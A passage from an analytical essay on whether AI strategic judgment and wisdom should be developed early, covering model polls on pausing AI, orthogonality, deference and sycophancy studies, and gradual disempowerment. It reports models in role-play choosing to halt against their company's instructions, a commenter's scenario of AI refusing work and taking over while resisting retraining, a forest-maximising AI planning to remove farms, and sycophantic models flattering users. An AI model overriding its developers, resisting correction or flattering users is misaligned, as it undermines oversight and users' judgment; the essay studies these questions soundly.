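Goldhaber also worries that the advice may fragment. If different models tolerate different amounts of risk, some groups will follow cautious advice while others race ahead, and then even the cautious groups may feel they have to race. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Most of the models had stable risk attitudes, and those that were bolder than others in one task tended to be bolder in the rest. Two governments could therefore get different recommendations from the same facts because they use different models. But the models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, so the models might still disagree less than the officials they advise.

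Goldhaber's suggested remedies are testing whether models have good habits of reasoning and giving them a shared body of knowledge to reason from. He is more optimistic about improving outside institutions, such as structured debate between advisers, than about perfecting each model.

### What models answer when people ask about slowing down

One commenter on Dai's post thought that AI would need only better general reasoning to recommend a slowdown. The commenter imagined GPT-6 answering that experts disagree so sharply about alignment that people should probably slow down unless they want to take a big risk. In September 2026, the Korean journalist An Se-jun asked three models whether AI development should slow down, in *챗GPT·클로드·제미나이에 물었다..."AI 개발 늦춰야 할까?"* (2026), and got fairly similar answers. Claude Opus 5 favoured slowing the most advanced AI if participation was broad and outsiders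 could verify it. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured a slowdown for advanced systems whose abilities had clearly outpaced people's means of controlling them. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred to speed up safety research and to slow only the release of unproven autonomous systems. Sol and Opus 5 added that their training might have shaped their answers.

Other wordings produce quite different answers. In Opper's *Should we pause the development of AI?*, an informal poll on an AI company's website, all six models voted no. Opper's *At what level of risk of catastrophe would it be better to...* asked how high the risk would have to be to favor a worldwide pause. Of 47 models, 46 chose 10% or lower, including six that would not accept even one chance in a million.

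Models also put the actual risk quite high. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question had a median of 5% but varied far more, with many above 50% or at zero. Combined with the threshold poll, the models' estimates seem to justify a pause that the six models rejected.

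The models' reasons explain part of the conflict. All six answers included the objection that a pause would be impractical, unenforceable or ignored by rivals, and most included the concern that it would give the lead to less careful developers. These objections are compatible with wanting a pause that everyone kept. But none of the answers considered how people might enforce one, which is where a strategist of the kind Dai wants would start. Some of the unanimity may also come from the form of the question, because *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever "no" means.

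*Suppose you are an early AGI*, another of Opper's polls, asked each model to imagine that it had calculated a 1% chance of disaster, that its company thought the risk was smaller, and that only a permanent halt would help. Of 46 models, 28 chose to continue and 18 chose to stop permanently. GPT-5.4, which had voted against a pause when asked the plain question, chose to stop permanently against its company's instructions. GPT-5.1 chose to continue, partly on the grounds that overriding people in this way would amount to seizing control. Role-play is weak evidence of what a model would do, but the answers that favoured stopping were often the kind of unilateral decision that Dai's proposal is meant to avoid. When Opper offered six newer models five options ranging from an all-out race to an indefinite stop, they all chose to race but slow down moderately.

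So a model's answer depends heavily on whether the question mentions enforcement, a level of risk or a role to play. The risk estimate seems steadier. In Kauk's study, letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess, although it widened the range of uncertainty. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This fits the idea that more competent AI will estimate a higher risk. But Kauk used only one wording, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. He thinks the figure probably reflects what people have written, filtered through training, rather than an independent judgment. If he is right, the models' agreement gives officials little evidence beyond what people have already written.

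### Whether the advice would change anything

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that plenty of people are already competent enough to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. Events later in 2026 made this objection stronger. In June, Anthropic proposed a system that would let laboratories verify that their rivals had slowed down (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. In July, employees asked the American government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies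 to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

These men have about as much influence over AI as anyone, but they still faced the old obstacles. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that companies tied to AI make up about 40% of the American stock market's value, and described fears that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

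The objection is convincing against the first half of Dai's proposal, since one more warning that the race is dangerous would add little. It is weaker against the second half, in which AI helps to arrange the pause. Chinese officials have good reason to distrust advice from American executives, but they might trust a Chinese system that reached the same conclusion by methods they could check. Another commenter hoped that an impartial system could find a strategy worth recommending to everyone, but admitted that none may exist. Most of the value of Dai's idea therefore seems to come from having AI work out the pause's terms and inspections, although Dai mentions only argument, persuasion and advice.

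There may also be too little time between AI systems becoming good enough to help design an agreement and their successors making it pointless. A commenter saw no reason why AI systems wouldn't "breeze past" the useful level of competence. If the interval is three months, governments will hardly have begun to negotiate. Dai's supporters can answer that this is a reason to train strategy deliberately, since the interval grows if strategic competence develops before other abilities.

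The commenter who said that competent people already exist also predicted that AI systems might well refuse to improve themselves until they had solved alignment, but that in most of the futures where this refusal succeeded, it would be because they had taken over. Until then, their developers could keep retraining them to stop protesting and continue the work. The first systems able to take over would not yet be overwhelmingly superior to people, so they might not be able to show people much mercy, even if they were inclined to. The commenter also worried that the retraining might work, leaving AI systems unable to assess the risks of more capable AI accurately.

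This prediction assumes that developers would respond to a warning with more training. Anthropic's proposal gives some reason to doubt that all of them would, though a company that wants everyone to pause may still continue as long as its rivals do. If the commenter is right, recursive self-improvement might stop for a while, as Dai hopes, but people would have no say in when it restarted.

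## The case against: good judgment serves any goal

The general case for developing AI judgment early and Dai's plan for a pause assume that better judgment will mostly serve good ends and that people can use it well. Sceptics doubt this for three separate reasons. Good judgment helps with any project, including harmful ones. People may have no way to check whether an AI's judgment is good. And people may think less for themselves as the AI's advice improves.

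### Skill without good aims

A hostage negotiator and a con artist both need to work out what a frightened person wants to hear. Foresight and planning can also serve good or bad goals. For example, a bank's head of security and a robber may both want to know when the guards change shift. If AI supplies these skills earlier, harmful projects will benefit along with good ones. The most serious harmful projects would be a takeover by a misaligned AI, a reckless rush to build more capable AI, or a seizure of power by a small group.

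An AI's own goals raise the same problem. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. More intelligence would make it better at counting, but would not by itself make it want anything else.

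The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom does not infer from it that harmful goals are likely. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis applies almost directly to strategic judgment. But he leaves aside richer notions of rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

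Supporters of AI wisdom can reply that wisdom is one of these richer notions. A wise person would see something wrong with ignoring Tuesdays, and a wise AI would examine its goals as well as pursue them. Of the seven psychological theories of wisdom that Johnson and colleagues compare, four include concern for others or for the common good. Chris Leong wants people to build wise AI advisers, but he accepts the orthogonality thesis and sees no reason why wisdom would be an exception. He does think that making an AI wiser might also improve its alignment somewhat.

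If "wisdom" includes good aims by definition, then every wise AI has good aims, but developers still have to find out whether a particular system is wise or merely clever. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb also doubts that wisdom requires good aims. In *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) discusses Mephistopheles, the devil who buys Faust's soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will ruin Faust's life, so he presumably also knows which advice would make it go well, and Whitcomb calls him "wise but evil". Whitcomb also describes a sage who takes a drug for a fatal illness and becomes so depressed that he no longer values a good life, though visitors could still get good advice from him. An adviser may therefore be useful without caring about the right things, but Faust could not tell from the quality of his adviser's knowledge whether the adviser cared about them.

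Suppose an AI comes out of training with one final goal, to cover as much of the Earth as possible with wild forest. It carefully checks that this goal does not depend on a factual mistake or conflict with anything else it wants. It reads moral philosophy until it can explain the importance of human welfare better than most philosophers. It asks whether it would still want forest if it knew more, concludes that it would, and starts planning to remove the farms.

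Philosophers have long argued about a similar figure, an imaginary Caligula who enjoys torture and has perfectly consistent values. Kantians think nobody could reason flawlessly and still have such values. Humeans think somebody could, and that he would even have a reason to torture. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but say he would be acting wrongly. So the farmers are safe if the Kantians are right, but on the other two views the AI could reason carefully and still remove the farms.

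*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) treats an AI that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle almost anywhere in that space. If there is one true morality and reflection leads to it, every such AI would settle on the same goals. There could also be a moderate number of points where an AI could settle, some good for people and some bad. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

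The forest AI also has a reason to keep its goal, because there would be less forest if it stopped wanting forest. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He allows exceptions, such as an AI that already wants to become more compassionate. Careful thought could change that AI's goals, but only because somebody or something had given it that wish. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It defines wisdom as asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, and argues that developers have to build in this ability because it does not follow from intelligence.

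Some writers think that real minds are less flexible than the thesis allows. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolution made intelligence and values inseparable, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But those values may not protect others, because what one organism needs may be bad for another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) offers more relevant evidence. It reports asking a language model what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the model gave moral reasons for not causing unnecessary harm. Systems that understand morality this well do seem less likely to misread instructions crudely. But a system with harmful goals could give the same answer, because it can know the moral reasons without caring about them.

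The neutrality argument therefore seems right about strategic judgment and largely right about wisdom, unless developers can build in a concern for good ends. But this isn't enough to make the sceptics' case, because an ability that serves every goal can still reduce danger if most of the people who use it want to avoid disaster, or if careful users benefit from it more than others do. Few people think the world would be safer without accountancy, for example, even though it helps embezzlers as well as auditors.

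### Advice that nobody can check

Oscar Delaney's objection in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* applies even to an AI with good aims. He understands wisdom as good intuition, and people find intuitions much easier to report than to justify. He uses the Go program AlphaGo as a comparison. A person can follow its search through possible continuations (if White plays here, Black captures there), but its policy network can only list the moves it rates highly. Delaney suspects that connecting the network to a language model would add little except reasons invented afterwards.

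Delaney is thinking of a period when AI has better intuitions than people about important new topics but is not so superhuman that anyone should trust it blindly, and when people are still unsure whether it is aligned. For this period he would prefer a "Peter Singer AI" to a "Dalai Lama AI". The philosopher Peter Singer starts from moral beliefs that most people share and works out what follows from them. For instance, he argues that anyone who would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child should also give money to save children far away. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can look for the faulty step. A Dalai Lama AI would be full of insights, but nobody could retrace how it reached them. Delaney would leave overall moral judgments to people for now, and would consider handing important decisions to an all-wise AI only once people were very confident in it.

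A commenter restated the preference in terms of language models. A model can write out its reasoning step by step before answering, or it can rely on computation inside the network as it produces each word. The commenter would rather have AI that is superhuman at written reasoning, provided the writing accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

AlphaGo also shows why it is hard to have the reasoning without the intuition. As Delaney says, the search would be hopeless without the network, because the possible continuations multiply too fast. A Peter Singer AI advising on an arms treaty would likewise have to choose a few considerations out of thousands to reason about. Written reasoning mainly makes it easier to find errors in what the AI wrote down, so a minister could check every step of its argument and never learn that it had overlooked the clause that mattered most.

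Delaney's objection also depends on his definition of wisdom. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who worked with Johnson on wise machines, reports evidence from many countries that most cultures associate wise decisions mainly with deliberation. If those cultures are right, a wise AI might resemble Singer more than Delaney expects.

A simpler reply is that people often trust judgments they can't check. Delaney himself mentions firefighters who sense how dangerous a building is and doctors who know that a patient is in trouble without knowing how they know. A hospital listens to such a doctor because she has been right before. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen wants AI advisers to earn trust in the same way, through consistent performance that people can verify. He would test them on forecasts and strategy games, compare the answers of models of different sizes,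 and demand detailed justification for unexpected claims. For strategies that take years to play out, he suggests recording an AI's recommendation today and having the most trusted AI of ten years from now grade it.

This is a good reply where results are frequent and quick. A doctor sees thousands of patients, and a forecasting system can make thousands of forecasts a month. But nobody has a track record of advising on the arrival of superintelligence, and a government that has to decide this spring can't wait ten years to find out whether the advice was good. Ten thousand good forecasts about elections and oil prices are weak evidence that the forecaster understands a new alignment method. Delaney's objection is therefore strongest for rare, enormous decisions, where supporters most want AI advice.

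### People who stop judging for themselves

If an adviser is nearly always right, checking its advice soon seems like a waste of time, so people stop and the rare mistake gets through. An AI adviser's mistake can also spread further than a human's. If twenty finance ministries consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week, rather than the different mistakes their own economists would make. Goldhaber's hope for a public majority against a dangerous race requires advisers that reason in similar ways, but this similarity would spread a hidden bias just as efficiently.

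Several recent studies show how readily people give up their own judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

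In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, the AI group answered only 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for the others. But their average confidence score was about 76, compared with 30 for people working alone. Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When reminded of this before every question, people with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

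The experiments probably exaggerate the everyday danger, since the advice was almost always wrong, participants could lose only a few cents, and they had little chance to learn how bad the adviser was. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the advice, so they did not test whether people defer more as advice improves. They did find that a fluent answer can remove people's sense that they don't know, and an official who doesn't feel ignorant is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

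People may also prefer advisers that make their judgment worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

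Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a non-flattering one. After eight rounds, those with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, although it mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This result weakens the idea that advisers can simply earn trust over time, because users may reward an adviser for agreeing with them. A company that trains its adviser on users' ratings could then make it more popular and less wise.

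*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of real use. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

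Strategic advice probably has more in common with the conversations about relationships than with those about programming, because it also involves values and other people's motives, and because a failed plan gives much less clear feedback than a program that crashes. In one group of conversations, Claude acted as a moral judge in legal disputes, workplace conflicts and plans against opponents. It praised aggressive tactics with phrases such as "kill shot", and users accepted its verdicts without question. In others, people sent messages Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

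Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom reveals what the user did next. Moderate and severe problems became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversations people chose to rate had changed. Users rated conversations with these problems more favourably than average, as Cheng's experiments would suggest, but less favourably than average when they had shown regret about acting on the advice. Overall, the evidence shows that harmful deference already happens and that ratings are a poor defence against it, but not that most users of AI advice are losing their judgment.

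### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from individuals to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. Employers need staff, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate the public and keep its cooperation.

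AI could remove the need for people little by little. A company that insists on human approval for its investments may lose to one that lets AI decide faster and better. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of human influence makes the others harder to resist, because companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence events, or even to meet their basic needs, without any AI having planned it. They also argue that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

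Good AI judgment would add to this pressure, because companies have more reason to hand over decisions that AI makes well. Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to replace people working alone before AI agents replace both. If the AI shapes those teams' values, important work could start to diverge from what people want while people are still nominally in charge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. AI advice that helped people arrange a pause would break this assumption. Kulveit's argument also applies to AI that is good at accounting, songwriting or friendship, so holding back strategic judgment would not stop gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, which is a reason both to want better strategists and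 to fear depending on them.

Gooen responds to worries about deference by arguing that people already delegate nearly everything. Few computer owners understand the electrical engineering inside their machines, but they are better off leaving it to experts. He asks whether delegation serves people's interests, and he thinks future generations may consider the details of government as seldom as people now consider how a refrigerator works. He acknowledges that overconfident delegation and scheming AI deserve careful study.

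Sharma and colleagues partly agree. Someone with satellite navigation who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not control of her life. They make an exception for the skills people need to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values and act on those values. A refrigerator's owner knows what she wants from it and can tell when the milk is warm. A citizen who asks an AI how her country should weigh growth against safety may be asking partly what to want, and she might never see a clear sign that the advice was bad. Gooen's refrigerator comparison therefore works well for technical questions but much less well for choices about which goals to pursue.

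Delegation is also safer if people can take the decision back. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) uses focus groups and surveys of software engineering students, some of whom described relying on AI more and more. When they got stuck, they often turned to it again instead of repairing their own understanding. But some reclaimed their judgment after changes to the course gave them room to learn, and one who had called the reliance a "slippery slope" later wanted to write more code by hand. A ministry that had let its policy analysts go five years earlier would have to hire and train new ones before it could take its decisions back.

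## Can judgment be advanced without advancing AI in general?

Suppose a charity pays for a new way of training AI to foresee the effects of a policy, and ministries get a good AI adviser six months earlier. But the method works just as well for training AI to write code and design chips. Every laboratory copies it, and the dangerous systems that the ministries wanted advice about also arrive six months earlier. The ministries have no more time with the adviser before those systems arrive, and they have six months less to prepare in other ways.

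Developing AI judgment early can be differentially safe only if somebody can improve judgment more than they improve other AI capabilities. How much more depends on the value of having a tool sooner compared with the value of having more time to prepare, for example by passing laws and doing safety research. Forethought compares the two in its appendices.

### The comparison in numbers

Forethought makes the comparison in words, but it fits a simple inequality. Say the work brings the tool forward by T months and dangerous general AI forward by t months. People then have the tool for T − t extra months before the dangerous AI arrives. If each extra month with the tool removes an amount of danger b, and each lost month of preparation adds an amount c, the work makes the world safer when

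b × (T − t) > c × t

Here is an example with invented numbers. The tool comes six months earlier and general AI one month earlier, which leaves five extra months with the tool. Each of those months takes 0.05 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe, so the benefit is 0.25 points. The lost month of preparation adds 0.20 points. The work passes, but not by much, and a fairly small change in any one number reverses the verdict:

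| Quantity | Illustrative value | The work no longer helps at |
|---|---|---|
| How much earlier the tool arrives (T) | 6 months | 5 months or less |
| How much earlier general AI arrives (t) | 1 month | 1.2 months or more |
| Danger removed by each extra month with the tool (b) | 0.05 points | 0.04 points or less |
| Danger added by each lost month of preparation (c) | 0.20 points | 0.25 points or more |

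Equivalently, T divided by t must be greater than 1 + c/b. With these numbers, the work has to bring the tool forward more than five times as far as it brings general AI forward. For somebody who values a month with the tool as highly as a month of preparation, more than twice as far is enough. If the work brings both forward equally, as in the charity's case, it fails the condition however good the tool is.

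The inequality gives every month the same value, which is unrealistic. A month with a good adviser may help far more during treaty negotiations than it would a year earlier. Forethought expects going without such tools to do more harm as AI shapes more of what happens, so a tool that fails the test today might pass it later. But the lost month of preparation also comes at the end, when people can see the danger most clearly and have the best tools to deal with it.

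### Tools at the edge and at the centre

Forethought considers automated negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress. Developers could use an existing model to carry offers between two delegations without learning how to build a better one. Such tools could still speed up the development of general AI by creating excitement and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

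General long-range reasoning is at the other extreme. A model that can work toward a goal for months, and predict in week two that its plan will fail in week ten, would be useful for almost any large project, including AI research. Tools that automate research in one field fall in between, because their methods may help automate research in another.

Whether a tool for judgment advances AI in general depends as much on how people build it as on what it is for. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. It reports that the models got better at mathematics and general reasoning, although the training included no mathematics. Habits such as weighing each outcome by its probability became more common in the games and carried over to the maths problems. *Stratagem* (2026) found similar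 gains in mathematics, reasoning and programming, but only after changing the training, because ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks that work in only one game.

A negotiation program may therefore be peripheral even though training a model to negotiate is not. Neither experiment shows that such training would noticeably advance general AI, because laboratories can already train models directly on mathematics and programming.

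Forecasting offers more encouraging examples. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, rewarding good forecasts. On 265 new questions, the model had an average error score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and cost about a twentieth as much to run. The difference is tiny and Opus 4.5 was nearly a year old by then, but the small model beat the other leading models in the test by wider margins. A small team had apparently made a model a good deal better at forecasting without making it larger.

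*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) reports a similar result with a model of eight billion parameters, which matched much larger commercial models after training on questions generated automatically from news reports. The training also improved the model's calibration on unrelated tests. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is spillover too, but better calibration seems a less worrying by-product than better programming ability.

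### Judgment where feedback is scarce

Philosophy and long-range strategy, unlike the news, offer little feedback to train on. In a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Wei Dai asked Ben Goldhaber whether this makes good judgment inseparable from general progress. Dai noted that current AI learns far less than people do from each example and compensates by training on far more examples. It can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming, but it lags where examples are scarce. If good judgment in philosophy and strategy requires AI that learns as efficiently as people do, developing it would be a very large general advance. Dai also asked how anyone could keep such work from succeeding before people were ready in other areas, such as alignment.

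*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million words by adulthood, while the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments, close to a million times as many. Evolution is unlikely to explain this gap, because the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to store what a large model learns. Larger models learn more from each example, but by the essay's calculation even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much data. Closing the gap would apparently take a different way of learning.

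A new learning algorithm would be very hard to confine to improving judgment. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. An algorithm that could learn statecraft from a few hundred historical cases would probably also learn chip design from a few hundred chips. Forethought expects such an algorithm to come from AI systems that are already superhuman at AI research, which would be too late for it to help people decide whether to build those systems.

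Goldhaber's reply names two other routes, one of which is to pay for data and feedback on reasoning that is hard to score. In a podcast discussion of the Forethought paper, Vaintrob suggests collecting dated records of events so obscure that their outcomes are unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as developments in a tiny city. She also likes the idea of recording how experienced practitioners do their jobs.

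Simulations can supply feedback much faster. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) shows models a report on a strategy game at turn 60 and asks them to predict what will happen by later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers can also go back to turn 60, make one civilisation a republic or give it 500 gold, and replay the game, which is impossible with real history. They built this as a test, but a developer could also train models on it. But the game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting it may not carry over to adversaries who adapt as people do.

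The other route, which Goldhaber favours, is to build institutions such as structured debate around existing models. He thinks this is also less likely to improve the models themselves. This route seems the safest of the three but the least certain to work, because a debate between advisers who all misjudge the same rare situation may only make them more confident. Goldhaber does not answer Dai's question about succeeding too early.

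### Whether judgment rises with general ability

Researchers have a way to check whether a desirable quality is separate from general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to tests of AI safety. They worried that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They gave 26 chat models a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale.
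2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how far the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

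About half of the safety tests largely measured capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. For resistance to flattery it was −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter users more. These models are now very old, so the figures are best read as history. The lesson for AI judgment is that similar-sounding qualities can relate to capability in opposite ways, as knowing what is right and at least one kind of good behaviour did here.

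How closely calibration tracks general knowledge depends on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues compared two measures with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better, and it rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, when half of the answers turn out to be yes, is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster who gives 90% to the answer he favours and is right 80% of the time is overconfident, but he gets a better score of 0.17, mostly because he knows more.

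Later tests of forecasting fit this pattern. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a test on real events, models trained with more computation made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.67, only just statistically significant). Lee and colleagues compared later ForecastBench results with an index of general capability and found a correlation of 0.68. In their simulated game, the correlation was 0.63 for the nearest predictions and 0.48 over all time spans. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the typical correlation between two AI tests in different fields, such as mathematics and programming, is also 0.68. By this standard, forecasting real events is about as separate from general ability as programming is from mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recommends forecasting as "a valuable proxy for general intelligence". These correlations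 look higher because the tests include models from many different years, and the newest models beat the oldest at nearly everything.

Some parts of judgment do not improve as models become more capable. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used the same strategy game but asked models for a range of possible values as well as yes-or-no answers. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) but worse on ranges for the most distant turns (−0.42).

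The trouble came from fast growth that might suddenly stop. On simulated epidemics, which grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts infections, more capable models again gave worse ranges (−0.62). They gave better ranges when the growth was steady, not exponential, before it broke off (0.61). The more capable models recognised the growth more clearly and relied on it too much. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

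Merrill and colleagues chose several of their examples because the growth was known to have ended, which makes the failure look more common than it is. But it also appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, which they did not choose for that reason. Telling the models that the measles numbers described a disease removed most of the effect at the longest range, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. This weakness matters for advice about AI because AI's computing power and abilities have been growing exponentially and might not continue to.

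Training can also widen the gap between skill and calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a model rewarded only for right answers is not penalized for being confident when it is wrong, so its accuracy can improve while its calibration gets worse. Researchers have proposed adding a reward for calibration. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that models with high overall intelligence did not reliably have low rates of made-up answers, and that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, was better suited to giving factual answers than some more capable models.

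These correlations show whether judgment improves when general ability does, but t in the inequality depends on whether work on judgment improves general ability. Forecasting skill could rise with every new model even if training a model to forecast did not improve its programming. Experiments like *SPIRAL* are therefore more relevant to t. The correlations are mainly relevant to T, because there is little point in working hard to hasten an ability that the next model will have anyway.

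### Head starts that disappear

The most serious practical objection to the supporters' plans is that strategic competence may simply track general capability. If it does, a specially trained adviser will lead only until the next general model appears. Deep learning made older translation software obsolete in the same way. A charity that funds a forecasting company may also produce no head start, if it only displaces an investor who would have funded the company and now puts the money into something else. Automation may later make the company's product cheap to copy.

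Vaintrob accepts that most head starts will fade. But a treaty-drafting tool that GPT-6 would make obsolete could still help with talks held between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6. She adds that as AI progress speeds up, a month's lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now. Some gains can also outlast the tool, such as a good set of forecasting data that people can use with the next model.

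Forethought would also choose work that others are unlikely to do soon. Companies have less reason to build software for government officials, who often have little money to spend on it. Work that needs human participants or slow biological experiments is harder to automate later.

Vaintrob's best reply may be that models often have an ability months before anyone builds a usable product with it. Closing that gap makes the tool available sooner without requiring any new ability from the model, so t should be close to zero. The case for a new training method for strategic reasoning is weaker. The next general model may soon outperform an adviser trained with that method, which shrinks T, but other laboratories can keep using the method, so t stays the same.

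### Retraining a permitted model

Even a tool that passes the test when its developer releases it can fail later. In his note for Forethought, Will MacAskill says one problem for his international project is that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model (train it a little further) until it could do forbidden work such as automating AI research. *Do Your Own Research* shows that specializing a model can take little extra training, since about 2,100 questions turned a general model into a strong forecaster. Nobody has shown that turning a policy adviser into an AI researcher would be as easy. But unlike a superhuman chess program, a model that advises on AI policy would need a good deal of knowledge about how AI works, which would help with AI research.

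MacAskill proposes regular tests during training and supervisors inside the companies. These would make it harder for a company to break the rules, but they would not stop someone who downloads or steals the finished model. A company could keep the model on its own servers and refuse to let anybody retrain it, which would leave theft as the main danger. MacAskill would still accept slightly more risk from dangerous abilities in exchange for the helpful ones, or a small t for a large enough T.

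## Would better strategy make a misaligned AI more dangerous?

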